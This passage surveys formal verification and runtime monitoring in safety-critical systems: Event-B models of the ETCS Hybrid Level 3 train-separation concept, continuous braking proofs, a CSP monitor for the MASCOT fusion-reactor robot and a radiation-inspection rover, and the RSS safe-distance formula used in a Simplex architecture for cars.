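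RATP's practice of proving finished software provides the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of proof and testing, because both examine the same program. Bonvoisin reports that each time RATP did this, it found unsafe bugs that validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with proof cut the validation workload by about a quarter. The first application to a supplier's software cost as much as conventional validation, and the savings came with later changes. RATP is judging its own technique here, without a published count of bugs, but its findings are better evidence than a line's lack of accidents. Failed projects would also be informative, but ter Beek and colleagues have found no published report of one in the railway sector. They suspect that some of the pilot projects that companies quietly dropped were failures.

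## Keeping trains apart on a shared track

On a conventional railway, signals let only one train at a time into each section of track. Detectors beside the line, such as axle counters, register whether a section is occupied. A following train must wait until the whole section is clear, and shortening the sections means buying more detectors. Trains equipped for the European Train Control System (ETCS) can also report their positions by radio. Hybrid Level 3, an ETCS concept, uses these reports to split each detector section into several virtual subsections. A second train can then enter a section while the first is still in it.

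The ERTMS Users Group issued a specification of the concept in 2017. The organisers of ABZ, a conference on B, Event-B and similar methods, set the specification as a modelling problem for 2018, so several teams formalised the same document independently.

### Inferring where the trains are

A detector registers that something is in its section, but not what it is or how many trains there are. A position report identifies the train, but reports arrive only every few seconds and some trains send none. A train can vouch for the position of its rear end only if it has some means of confirming that no cars have come loose. The trackside computer combines both kinds of evidence and gives every virtual subsection one of four states:

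- free, if no train is there;
- occupied, if it contains one reporting train and nothing else;
- ambiguous, if it contains a reporting train and possibly something else;
- unknown, if it contains no reporting train but possibly something else.

A second computer, the radio block centre, sends each equipped train a movement authority, which is the stretch of subsections the train may use. If a train stops reporting for too long, a timer expires and the subsections ahead of it become unknown, up to the end of its authority. If a train splits, the front part may keep reporting while loose cars stand behind it. The computer then keeps the train's recorded rear end at its last confirmed position, so that the loose cars stay inside the reserved stretch. A "ghost train" is anything that a detector registers without a matching report, including a fault in the detector.

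There are twelve possible state changes. The specification lists their conditions in ordinary language in a three-and-a-half-page table, and some conditions take priority over others.

### Five models, from free movement to no collisions

In *An Event-B Model of the Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Standard*, Mammar, Frappier and colleagues (2018) develop the concept through five models, M0 to M4. They consider a single track on which all trains run in the same direction.

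M0 contains only trains and detector sections. Trains enter, move, split and leave without supervision, and they can collide. M1 adds position reports, so each train now has two positions, the physical one and the one stored in the trackside computer. M2 replaces detector sections with virtual subsections in both positions. Its gluing invariants require the old and new positions to agree, so if the front of a train is in a subsection in M2, it is in the detector section containing that subsection in M1. M3 adds movement authorities, timers and the four states. The absence of collisions appears only in M4.

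This order is unusual, since the first model normally already prohibits collisions. Refinement allows it because later steps may remove behaviour, including collisions. But the early models are then no help in the safety proof. The team later concluded that it would have been easier to start with only two states, free and occupied, prove that trains cannot collide in that model, and then add the other two states by refinement.

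Write occ(t) for the subsections that train t physically occupies and auth(t) for those in its authority. The safety argument then rests on two invariants:

```
separation      auth(s) ∩ auth(t) = ∅      for different trains s and t
obedience       occ(t) ⊆ auth(t)           for every equipped train t on the track

no collision    occ(s) ∩ occ(t) = ∅        for different equipped trains s and t
```

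The third line follows from the first two. If two trains shared a subsection, it would belong to both authorities, and no subsection does.

Under two further invariants, the known position of a train is never ahead of its physical position. A late report is therefore harmless, like the slow sensor in the gate example that still read "open" after the gate had closed. The computer only keeps some empty track reserved behind the train. This depends on the model's assumption that trains never move backwards, which ClearSy's engineers could not take for granted on the Flushing line.

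The separation invariant is easy to maintain because the specification leaves the calculation of authorities to other equipment. In the model, the supervisor can pick any authority that doesn't overlap another. Trains obey their authorities because guards on the movement events allow a train to advance only within its authority. Abrial avoided such guards in his press model. Here the guard stands for a driver or an onboard computer that brakes in time, and none of the five models includes a mechanism that would make the train stop.

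The theorem also leaves out some of the hazards that make the concept complicated. It covers collisions between equipped trains, but not collisions with unequipped ones. It doesn't directly cover loose cars either, because the 2018 model puts them in a separate set and the collision invariant doesn't apply to that set. And it requires every equipped train on the track to have an authority, whereas in one of the specification's example scenarios a train enters without one.

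### The proofs, and eight that are missing

The team revised the model for a later version of the specification. Mammar and colleagues (2020), in *A formal refinement-based analysis of the hybrid ERTMS/ETCS level 3 standard*, give the number of proof obligations for each layer:

| Model | What it adds | Obligations | Automatic | Guided by a person | Unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Trains on detector sections | 34 | 23 | 11 | 0 |
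| M1 | Position reports | 60 | 16 | 44 | 0 |
| M2 | Virtual subsections | 132 | 27 | 105 | 0 |
| M3 | Authorities, timers, states | 125 | 26 | 91 | 8 |
| M4 | No collisions | 36 | 9 | 27 | 0 |

Three more proofs for the constants bring the total to 390. The provers completed 102 of these (26%) automatically, compared with 92% for the software of line 14. M2 needed the most proofs, although it introduces no new event, because it replaces the position variables that all the existing events depend on. The final safety step took comparatively little proof work.

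The eight missing proofs concern whether the rules for changing states are deterministic. If two rules apply to the same subsection at once, it could receive two new states. Ruling this out requires showing that the rules' conditions exclude each other, which involves 47 cases. ProB could not search all the reachable states of M3, so the team used it as a constraint solver to look for states that satisfied the invariants and two conflicting conditions together. It found several.

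Such a state could mean that the specification is wrong, that the team misread it, or that the state can never arise and an invariant is missing. Mammar and colleagues, who are not railway signalling experts, could not tell which. Some of the conflicts probably come from the model, in which timers have no duration and can expire the moment they start. Others come from the specification's wording. For example, one condition refers to the train's previous subsection, but it is unclear whether the rule applies to a train without one.

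The 2020 article acknowledges that the proof of M4 depends on the eight open obligations in M3. The collision argument uses only authorities and obedience to them, so it would probably hold whether or not those obligations can be proved. But the state rules are the main content of the Hybrid Level 3 specification, and their consistency remained unproved.

### A second team's choices

Another team drew diagrams that a tool translated into Event-B. They began with an ordered list of trains that cannot overtake each other and reached the full set of rules after ten refinements, having established safety about halfway through. Some trains in the model have an authority that contains only free track, while others proceed on sight and rely on the driver to avoid collisions. The team proved that the authorities of the first kind never overlap. The model produced 621 proof obligations. Rodin's default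 provers discharged 47% of them, and a better selection of solvers discharged up to 95%, so low automation is partly due to the choice of tools.

This team also replayed the nine example scenarios in the specification. Three ran as described, five ran with differences, and one failed. In the failed scenario, a train's reports arrive so far apart that the train seems to jump over a subsection. The model updated the train's front and rear in one step when it needed two, and the same mistake had left a proof obligation that nobody could discharge. With an earlier version of the model, the team had found a more serious problem: withdrawing part of an authority is unsafe if the train has already entered that part. The next version of the specification no longer mentioned withdrawal.

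Mammar and colleagues object that this team's original safety property did not exclude collisions, because two trains with authorities could share a subsection. They also criticise Abrial for assuming, in his own submission, that a train can move only onto a free subsection, which in their view is the property to be proved. Their own obedience guard is open to a similar objection.

### A B model in charge of real trains

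In June 2017, the signalling company Thales asked the University of Düsseldorf, where ProB was developed, to help with a field demonstration for the Dutch rail operator ProRail, planned for that December on a British test track. Hansen, Leuschel and colleagues (2018), in *Using a Formal B Model at Runtime in a Demonstration*, describe how they met the deadline by having ProB execute the B model directly while the trains were running, instead of first translating it into code.

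Thales's radio block centre and the interlocking stayed as they were, apart from a connection that passed on the detector readings. The B model ran on a computer between them. It received detector readings and position reports, calculated the state of each virtual subsection, and sent the radio block centre signals for every subsection, as if each had its own detector. A surrounding program turned each incoming message into a call to one B operation and sent out the resulting state. When no messages came, it sent idle events so the timers could advance.

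Two people worked on the B model and three on the connections and the display. In one six-minute run, ProB took 0.03 to 0.14 seconds per event, except for one delay of 0.31 seconds. This is fast enough for trains that report every few seconds. The demonstrations in November and December 2017 used real and simulated trains and covered all the required scenarios. A screenshot of ProB running in real time shows one train following another on the same occupied track section, in a different virtual subsection, which is what the concept is meant to allow.

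### Errors in the written concept

While modelling the specification, the team sent its writers more than thirty reports. Some were about vocabulary, such as "integer", which means that a train is complete. The term sometimes referred to the train's latest report and sometimes to the computer's own conclusion, and the rule for getting from one to the other was incomplete. A more basic problem was that the specification didn't settle whether a change in a detector reading should update a train's recorded location by itself or only together with a position report. The team tried both and chose to require the position report, but the specification's writers later decided that the detector change was enough.

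One error came down to a single word. A free subsection becomes unknown if

```
the detector section is occupied
and (no authority has been issued  or  no train is located in the section)
```

Suppose a train with a valid authority enters an empty section. The detector reacts before the next position report arrives, so for a short time the computer locates no train there. The condition is then true, and the computer treats a regular train as a ghost. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the "or" should be an "and". Mammar and colleagues had copied the "or" into their 2018 model, but it did not prevent their collision proof. The mistake makes the system too cautious, which reduces capacity but does not violate a safety invariant.

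Another error was dangerous and could occur when a train's radio failed. For example, a train in detector section A has an authority that reaches through section B into section C, and its radio fails. It drives on, as it may, until it is entirely inside C. When its timer expires, the specification marks the subsections ahead of its last reported position as unknown, but stops at the first free detector section. B is free because the train has already left it, so the subsections in C remain marked as free even though the train is there. A train behind could then receive an authority to enter C.

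The team found this by adding a model of the physical trains and comparing their positions with the computed states. In the model by Mammar and colleagues, the same situation could not lead to a collision, because a silent train keeps its authority and no other authority may overlap it. Neither team modelled a real radio block centre, so their results do not show whether one would enforce the same rule.

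### What the trial left open

The Düsseldorf team did not prove any properties of their model because they had no time. They wrote later that they did not yet understand the concept well enough to see why it was safe. The test track had no switches in use, and trains ran in one direction during each run. A successful demonstration on a few days provides little evidence about how the system handles rare combinations of lost messages and expiring timers.

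The team was particularly concerned about the order of messages. When a train passes from one section to the next, the computer receives up to three updates: one section becomes free, another becomes occupied, and the train reports its position. The team used ProB to try different orders for the same movement and found that the track could end up in two different states depending on the order. A live run covers only one order, so the team recorded every event and replayed the runs afterwards.

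Running the model directly avoided errors in translating it into code, but the trains then depended on ProB, which could have errors of its own. That is acceptable for a supervised demonstration. For passenger service, someone would have to show that ProB executes B correctly and always responds in time.

### Bringing in the brakes

In all these models, a train jumps from one subsection to the next, and the obedience guard forbids any move beyond its authority. A real train travelling at 40 metres per second cannot obey such a guard at the last moment, because with a steady deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared it needs v²/2b = 1,600/1.6 = 1,000 metres to stop. To prove that the train stays within its authority, a modeller has to describe its motion between events.

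Ordinary Event-B has no notation for continuous change. Richard Banach's Hybrid Event-B adds "pliant" events, during which variables change continuously. Stankaitis (2023), in *Formal Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that Hybrid Event-B has no tool support. He and his colleagues therefore use a framework by Guillaume Dupont, which leaves the Event-B language unchanged and adds real numbers, continuous functions and differential equations as mathematical theories in Rodin. Differential dynamic logic, by contrast, has differential equations built into its programs.

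In Dupont's framework, a continuous variable such as a train's position is a function of time. At time t, the function is defined from 0 to t. A continuous event extends it to some later time t′, subject to three conditions:

```
up to t            the function stays as it was
from t to t′       it solves the given differential equation
at every moment    its value stays within a permitted region H
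```

This adds two kinds of proof obligation. An invariant must hold throughout the interval, since a train could be in the right place at t and t′ but in the wrong place in between. The event must also be feasible, meaning that for some t′ later than t, a solution exists that stays inside H.

### A speed controller inside a signalling system

The first refinement in the model by Stankaitis and his colleagues introduces a train with position p, speed v and mass M:

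```
dp/dt = v
dv/dt = (f − (a + b·v + c·v²)) / M
```

Here f is the force the controller sets, and the inner bracket is the Davis formula for resistance from the rails and air. While the train's position plus its stopping distance is short of E, the end of its authority, the controller may choose any force within the engine's limits. Otherwise it enters a restricted mode and must choose a force that lets the train stop in time.

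The safety invariant is that p ≤ E at every moment so far. The proof is short because of the region H, which contains only those states in which p + StopDist ≤ E. As a stopping distance is never negative,

```
p  ≤  p + StopDist  ≤  E
```

The hard part is now proving feasibility. The modeller must show that the controller can always choose a force that keeps the train inside H, and that the equation always has a solution that does so. Stankaitis gives a small discrete example of the same trade-off. If an action requires only that the new value satisfy the invariant, the invariant is trivial to prove, but the modeller has to show that such a value exists.

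The model assumes a few general properties of the function StopDist. The proof does not cover the algorithm that computes StopDist on board, for real brakes and possibly wet rails. The obedience guard of the discrete models has become a theorem about motion that depends on the stopping distance being correct.

In this first refinement, E can change without the model specifying where the new value comes from. The second refinement specifies this by adding further trains, communication centres, interlockings and switches, all connected by messages. A train that nears the end of its authority sends a request with its position. The centre replies with a new end point that lies beyond the old one but short of the next train and the next switch. If the route leads over a switch, the interlocking has to lock it first. The train updates E only when the reply arrives. This exchange never shortens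 an authority, so the model avoids the case that Sabatier and Burdy found hard on the Flushing line.

### Proving continuous steps

The two refinements produced 140 proof obligations, 55 for the speed controller and 85 for the communicating system. Rodin proved 107 of them automatically. Of these, 43 only check that expressions are well defined, so the result may not be as much better than Hybrid Level 3's as it looks. All eight feasibility obligations of the speed controller needed manual proof.

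Stankaitis tried to reduce the manual proof work with reachability analysis, in which a program computes a region containing every state the equations can lead to from a given set of starting values. If the whole region lies inside H for some period, the event is feasible. JuliaReach automated all eight feasibility proofs and four invariant proofs, reducing the controller's interactive proofs from nineteen to seven. However, the translation from Event-B to JuliaReach was still manual, and Rodin would not detect a translation mistake that led JuliaReach to analyse the wrong equation.

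The team also translated the controller by hand into Simulink, a simulation program, and ran it with resistance values for a French high-speed train. Simulation can reveal implausible behaviour in the model that violates none of the invariants, such as a train braking far too early.

### Refinement with a tolerance

Exact refinement is awkward for physical models. Engineers like to replace a complicated equation by a simpler one whose solutions are nearly the same, but "nearly the same" does not satisfy a gluing invariant that requires equal positions. Dupont's framework therefore includes a theory of approximation. In an approximate refinement, the gluing invariant requires only that the two positions never differ by more than a fixed amount δ:

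```
|p_detailed(t) − p_simple(t)|  ≤  δ      at every moment t
```

Safety then carries over to the detailed model, with the margin reduced by δ. If the train in the simple model always stops at least 20 metres before the end of its authority, and δ is 5 metres, the detailed train stops at least 15 metres before it. If δ were 25 metres, the proof would not guarantee that the detailed train stops in time. Tolerances also add up, so a second approximation with a δ of 3 metres would reduce the guaranteed margin from 15 metres to 12.

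The bound has to hold for the whole journey or be renewed along the way, because small errors in motion grow over time. If the simple model's acceleration is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, its position is off by 18 metres after a minute. New position measurements can keep the difference small if they have a guaranteed maximum error. An estimate that is within five metres 99.9% of the time has no guaranteed maximum error, so it cannot be used to set δ.

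## A remote-handling robot checked against a CSP model

In the ProRail trial, the output of a B model determined where real trains could go. A formal model can also be used in a monitor, a program that compares the running system with the model and reports violations without changing the system's actions. Luckcuck (2021), in *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP*, built one for MASCOT, a robot that engineers use to work inside a nuclear fusion reactor. He wrote a CSP model from the robot's safety design, checked it with FDR, and then used it to assess event logs.

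### Two coupled pairs of arms

MASCOT services the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental reactor at Culham in England with a radioactive interior. An operator in a control room moves one pair of arms by hand, and a second pair, which a long jointed boom carries into the reactor, copies the movements. According to Owen and Skilton's *Remote Handling at JET*, each motor in a remote arm produces a torque proportional to the difference between its position and that of the matching motor in the control room. The control-room motor produces the opposite torque, scaled by a factor the operator selects, so the operator can feel when the remote gripper pushes against something.

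JET has stopped its plasma experiments, and MASCOT now helps dismantle the reactor. According to Scott, in *Refreshed priorities for JET Decommissioning and Repurposing (JDR)*, operators have used MASCOT to remove 66 sample tiles and components, and about 3,000 more are to follow.

Luckcuck's study concerns an upgrade, MASCOT 6. *MASCOT 6*, by Skilton, Hamilton and colleagues, describes the upgrade mainly as a replacement for obsolete motors and electronics, but it also adds an autonomous mode for simple repetitive jobs. That mode creates a new hazard because the coupling works in both directions. When the remote arms move by themselves, the control-room arms move too and could hit the operator.

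The safety design therefore distinguishes two modes. Pressing a foot pedal selects hands-on mode, and releasing it selects autonomous mode, which halves the speed limit. If the arms exceed the limit, the safety subsystem triggers a protective stop.

### From sentences to processes

The safety design, a confidential document in ordinary English, describes seven safety functions. Luckcuck modelled six of them: the stops, a key switch that triggers an emergency stop, two key switches that put the arms into maintenance states, the speed check and the change of mode. The functions affect each other. For example, exceeding the speed limit does not trigger a stop while the control-room arms are under maintenance.

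Some sentences went into CSP almost word for word. "Initiate a Protective Stop if the speed threshold is exceeded" became

```
speed?s:Unsafe → protective_stop
```

Here `speed?s` is an event that carries a value s, and `:Unsafe` restricts it to values in the set of unsafe speeds. Each safety function became a process, except that the stops and the emergency key switch share one. With shorter names and a few lines left out, the processes for the mode and the speed check look like this while the robot is in autonomous mode:

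```
MODE_AUTO  = pedal.down → enter_hands_on → MODE_HANDS_ON
           □ enter_safe_state → MODE_SAFE

SPEED_AUTO = speed?s:Safe → speed_ok → SPEED_AUTO
           □ speed?s:Unsafe → protective_stop → enter_safe_state → SPEED_SAFE
           □ enter_hands_on → SPEED_HANDS_ON
           □ enter_safe_state → SPEED_SAFE
```

The two processes run in parallel and must perform `enter_hands_on` and `enter_safe_state` together. Only the mode process reacts to the pedal, and it passes the change on to the speed process through `enter_hands_on`.

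The whole model has about 810 lines, including comments, and FDR counted 321 states and 804 transitions. It is this small partly because Luckcuck modelled a single speed, although the design requires speed monitoring at three joints of each arm. The document also left some points open, so he assumed that the robot can be in only one operating state at a time and that nobody is pressing the pedal when the system starts.

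### A requirement as a process

The document mixes its safety requirements in with its descriptions. One of them is that the foot pedal is "the only way for Hands-on Mode to be entered". Luckcuck wrote it as a process of its own, and FDR checked that the model of the whole subsystem refines it:

```
HMM1 = pedal.down → enter_hands_on → HMM1

accepted   ⟨pedal.down, enter_hands_on⟩
rejected   ⟨pedal.down, enter_hands_on, enter_hands_on⟩
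```

The second trace enters hands-on mode once with the pedal and once without it. The comparison must exclude events that do not appear in HMM1, such as speed readings, or every trace containing one would fail.

HMM1 is slightly stricter than the English sentence because it also forbids pressing the pedal twice without a mode change in between. To meet such requirements, the model contains an extra process that makes the mode change directly follow the pedal press.

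Another requirement is that autonomous mode begins when the control system indicates that the robot has left hands-on mode. The corresponding process uses internal choice (⊓), so either someone releases the pedal and autonomous mode follows, or the robot enters autonomous mode for some other reason. With external choice, the robot would pass a check that records refusals only if it always offered both options.

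### A pedal pressed at the wrong moment

FDR's deadlock check exposed a gap in the safety design. When the robot is in autonomous mode and the speed process receives an unsafe speed, the speed process performs `protective_stop` and is then ready only for `enter_safe_state`. If the operator presses the pedal just before that, the mode process is ready only for `enter_hands_on`. Each process then waits for an event that the other does not offer, so the model deadlocks.

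Instead of getting stuck, a real machine built from the same document might change the speed limit between the unsafe reading and the stop, which would be worse. The hands-on limit is twice the autonomous limit, so a speed 50% above the autonomous limit would become acceptable. The MASCOT engineers confirmed that this was wrong and that the speed check should take precedence. In the corrected model, the mode process waits after every speed reading until the speed process responds with `speed_ok` or `protective_stop`.

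Checking traces against HMM1 would not have revealed the deadlock. In the deadlocked run, the operator presses the pedal and the mode never changes. HMM1 allows that run because ⟨pedal.down⟩ is the beginning of a valid trace. The fault is also hard to find by testing because the operator must press the pedal in the short interval between two automatic reactions.

### Judging the logs

Luckcuck then reused the corrected model, without further changes, to check logs. His tool, Varanus, translates each logged event into a CSP event, using a mapping written by hand for each system. It then uses FDR to check whether the model can perform the resulting trace. A log fails if the arms reach an unsafe speed and carry on without a protective stop.

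MASCOT 6 was still under development, and the robot then in use did not produce the information that the monitor needs, as the research group's website, Autonomy and Verification, acknowledges. Luckcuck therefore constructed the logs himself from older MASCOT logs and conversations with the engineers. In two of the eleven scenarios with published times, the arms exceed the limit and try to continue. Varanus rejected these two after 84 and 66 of their 193 events and accepted the other nine. These results show that the tool works as intended on violations its author put in the logs, but they provide no evidence about the real robot's behaviour.

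FDR checked recorded logs fast enough, taking 0.31 seconds for 1,001 events and 20.6 seconds for 100,001. It was too slow for checking during operation, because it had to start again from the first event whenever a new one arrived. A 193-event scenario took 6.8 seconds this way, compared with 0.15 seconds as a recorded log. That averages about 0.035 seconds per event, but each check takes longer as the log grows, and real MASCOT logs contain many thousands of records.

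### A faster monitor and a rover

The new version in *Varanus* (Luckcuck, Ferrando and Faruq, 2025) removes this bottleneck by using FDR only once, at the start, to obtain the model's states and transitions. It then tracks the current state and looks up whether the next event is possible there. On the paper's test case, this took about 0.0004 seconds per event, however long the log was.

The test case is a simulated rover that measures radiation at five points in a nuclear waste store. If the level is red or orange, the rover must return to the entrance, which is waypoint 0, and abort the mission. The following traces differ in one reading:

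```
accepted   ⟨mission_start, inspect.2, radiation.Green, move.2⟩
rejected   ⟨mission_start, inspect.2, radiation.Red,   move.2⟩
```

The team recorded a run of 243 events, which Varanus accepted, and then inserted faults. Varanus stopped after 51 events when the rover ignored a red reading, after 49 when a movement came before its inspection command, and after 121 when the rover moved to a different waypoint than commanded. All these checks used recorded logs. Connecting the tool to the running simulation proved difficult, and the team postponed it.

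Robots emit many events that a model leaves out. Varanus treats these events as errors in strict mode and ignores them in permissive mode. The rover tests used permissive mode, which avoids false alarms but lets through any dangerous action the modeller never thought of.

The opposite mismatch, where the model contains events that the robot does not log, is harder to handle. If MASCOT's logs left out the pedal and the mode changes, a monitor could not determine which speed limit applied, and therefore whether a speed between the two limits required a stop. Varanus checks for such ambiguity before monitoring begins by hiding the unlogged events and testing whether the model is still deterministic. If it isn't, Varanus does not start.

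The rover model also has a gap like that of the gate with the dead sensor. It always allows a radiation reading but never requires one. If the radiation sensor failed completely, the rover could still visit every waypoint and finish its mission, and the monitor would accept the log.

### What a log can show

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that a finite log can show that a system has violated a safety property but generally not that the system satisfies it. A later event could still violate the property. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore gives monitors three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. He calls a property monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed so far, some further observations would lead to a verdict of true or false.

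Many liveness properties fail this test. One example is the requirement that autonomous mode eventually follows whenever the operator releases the pedal. A log cannot refute it, because the change may still come, or confirm it, because a later release may not be followed by autonomous mode. Adding a deadline, such as 200 milliseconds, makes the requirement a safety property, and a timestamped log can then show a violation. The MASCOT model has no clock, so if the safety subsystem crashes immediately after an unsafe speed reading and the log ends there, the log passes.

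A monitor is also limited to what the log contains. Bollig gives the example of a system in which an error is invisible and everything observable afterwards looks the same as it would without the error, so no monitor can detect it. A speed sensor on MASCOT stuck at a low value would be one such error, since the log would be identical to that of an arm moving slowly.

FDR found the pedal fault by trying every order of events in the model. A monitor would have found it only if an operator had pressed the pedal at the wrong moment while the monitor was running. Even then, it would have reported the fault only after the arms had moved too fast. Preventing the movement requires a program that can override the controller, such as a shield.

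A monitor has the advantage of needing only events, whereas the proofs for line 14 needed the program's text. If a trained network moved MASCOT's arms in autonomous mode, the CSP model of the pedal, the speed limit and the stop would still apply unchanged. Bollig recommends monitoring particularly for such black-box systems, where an observer can see only the system's behaviour.

The benefit is smaller when the learned component produces the log entries itself. Suppose a network estimates the radiation level from a camera image of a dial and reports green when the needle is on red. The monitor then accepts `move.2` and has no other source to check the reading against.

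### Verdicts before the event

A monitor can sometimes give its verdict earlier if it uses the model to look ahead. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, added this to the rover's monitor. The original Varanus still checks each event against the CSP model. If the event is valid, another program considers all the ways in which the model could continue from there. It compares them with a property in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements with "always" and "eventually". There are four possible results:

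```
rejected       the model does not allow the events seen so far
true           every continuation in the model satisfies the property
false          no continuation in the model satisfies it
inconclusive   some continuations satisfy it and others do not
```

The program combines the model with an automaton for the property, and separately with one for its negation. After each event, it checks whether each combination still has an infinite run from that point. If the combination with the negation has none, no continuation the model allows can violate the property, and the verdict is true. Because the automata describe infinite runs but missions end, the program adds an infinite series of `skip` events after the last real one.

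Take the property that the rover eventually completes its mission. After a red reading, the model allows only one continuation:

```
radiation.Red → move.0 → mission_abort
```

Completion is now impossible, and the monitor reports this two events before the abort. An operator could use the time to plan another inspection. Ferrando and colleagues ran the monitor 27 times, with results such as these:

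| Mission | Property | Verdict | Event at which the monitor decided | Event at which the outcome was plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The rover completes the mission | True | 25 | 25 |
| Normal | The rover visits all five waypoints | True | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading, then abort | The rover completes the mission | False | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading, then abort | A hazardous reading leads to an abort | True | 10 | 11 |
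| Orange reading, then abort | The rover completes the mission | False | 13 | 15 |

Prediction gained nothing for the completion of a normal mission, because until the very end another reading could have forced an abort. The eight-event gain for the waypoints is less impressive than it seems, because it is measured against the end of the mission. A simple counter would also have shown at the last waypoint that the rover had visited all five.

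The gain depends on how many of the later events are already fixed. In artificial models where one event determines the outcome and a forced series of events follows, the monitor reached its verdict 2 events early when the series had 1 event and 21 events early when it had 20.

Looking ahead is expensive. For the rover, the average cost was 1.84 milliseconds per event, of which the original conformance check took only 0.19. The team also tried artificial models in which every state has a transition to every other:

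| States in the model | Preparation | Conformance check per event | Prediction per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 s | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 50 | 1.8 s | 0.3 ms | 7.6 ms |
| 100 | 25 s | 0.6 ms | 65 ms |
| 200 | 390–397 s | 1 ms | 702–757 ms |

MASCOT's safety model has 321 states, more than the largest of these models, but only 804 transitions, compared with 40,000 in the artificial model with 200 states. Prediction might therefore be computationally feasible for it, though nobody has published a trial.

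### When the model is wrong

A prediction holds only if the robot keeps behaving as the model allows. After a red reading, the monitor may report that an abort is certain. If a faulty rover then drives on to the next waypoint, the verdict changes from true to rejected. Bollig proves that a monitor's conclusive verdicts are permanent, but only for continuations that the system model contains. Ferrando and colleagues therefore treat rejection as a separate result, which means that the monitor can no longer use the model to predict the rover's behaviour, not that the rover has violated the property.

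A verdict of "true" on the abort property can depend very little on what the robot does. In the rover model that Luckcuck and colleagues published in 2025, every hazardous reading leads to an abort, so by the definition above the monitor should report the property as true from the first event of every mission, before the rover has measured anything. In the 2026 experiments, the verdict came only one event before the abort, so the model used there probably differed a little, perhaps by allowing further readings on the way back. In either version, the verdict follows from the modeller's assumption that the rover obeys the abort rule, and a rover with a defective controller would receive the same verdict until its first wrong move.

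If the model forbids something harmless, the monitor raises false alarms, and an engineer has to work out whether the robot or the model is at fault. If the model allows too much, as with the missing radiation readings, the monitor misses violations, and its predictions stay inconclusive for longer because it has to account for futures that cannot happen. No alarm reveals this second kind of error, so someone has to find it by reading the model or checking it against further requirements.

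## A car that keeps a proved safe distance around an unverified planner

A car at motorway speed needs a monitor to detect an unsafe gap and something to apply the brakes in response. The Simplex architecture adds a baseline controller that can do the braking. This controller is designed primarily for safety and is simple enough to verify. An advanced controller drives most of the time and may be anything, including a neural network that nobody can verify. A decision module checks the situation in every control cycle, switches to the baseline controller when safety requires it, and switches back afterwards.

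In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) modelled a car that keeps a safe distance even though its planner is unverified. Their proof covers the baseline controller and the switching between it and the planner, but treats the planner as a black box. Shields similarly block a trained agent's unsafe actions without requiring the agent itself to be verified.

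The decision module must determine from the present situation whether the baseline controller could still prevent a collision. For one car following another, it uses a safe distance calculated with a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules published by the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

### Deriving the distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes a collision. They do not require that it is never in one, because a car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot escape if neighbouring cars steer into it. They turn common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. They reject road testing as an alternative because showing a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles,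 and a change to the planning software would mean starting again.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The symbols are:

```
v_r, v_f    speeds of the rear and the front car
ρ           response time of the rear car
a           greatest acceleration of the rear car while it responds
β_min       braking rate that the rear car reaches after responding
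β_max       hardest braking expected of the front car
```

Until both cars stand still, they cover these distances:

```
rear car, responding    v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ²
rear car, braking       (v_r + ρ·a)² / 2β_min
front car, braking      v_f² / 2β_max
```

The initial gap must make up the difference, so the RSS distance is

```
d = max(0,  v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2β_min) − v_f²/(2β_max))
```

This calculation compares only the stopping points, which is enough to rule out an earlier collision because the formula assumes that β_min is smaller than β_max. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car had the stronger brakes, the cars could collide before stopping even though their calculated stopping points were well apart, so the formula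 would no longer be valid.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a = 3, β_min = 4 and β_max = 8 m/s²:

```
ρ = 1 s      30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3  ≈  111 m
ρ = 0.5 s    15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3  ≈   83 m
```

The faster response shortens the safe distance by 28 metres. About 15 metres of that come from the shorter time at the original speed, and most of the rest is because braking begins at a lower speed.

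The gap may fall below this distance, but the rear car must then brake by at least β_min after its response time, until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction over these episodes. The cars cannot collide while the gap is long enough, and the distance is defined so that they do not collide during the braking either.

Such derivations are easy to get slightly wrong by hand. In *Minimum safe distance*, Braun (2018) corrected a small error that a reader had found in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since formalised the car-following rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, proved that it prevents collisions, and refined the model into Python code for simulation.

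### A front car with better brakes

Suppose the rear car keeps exactly 111.4 metres, but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The front car then stops after 45 metres instead of 56. In the worst case, the rear car needs another 11 metres to stop, and hits the stationary car at about 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

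Even then, the cars might not crash. In the calculation, the rear car accelerates for a full second and then brakes at only 4 m/s². Braking at 4.4 m/s² would have prevented the crash in this example. The pessimistic assumptions about the rear car leave a margin that can make up for a wrong assumption about the front car, but nobody has proved how large that margin is in general.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know β_max, the front car's maximum braking. Setting it very high makes the assumption safer but the driving more timid. If the front car's braking is assumed to be unlimited, the last term disappears, and the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary. In the example, this requires a gap of 168 metres. The researchers want regulators to choose the values.

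### Stopping on the shoulder

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a condition that can be checked immediately, such as a minimum distance, paired with a "proper response" that is safe if the condition holds when the response starts. This fits the Simplex architecture well, because the decision module can check the condition and the baseline controller can carry out the response. Each rule covers one kind of traffic situation, so the planner runs without this protection where no rule applies.

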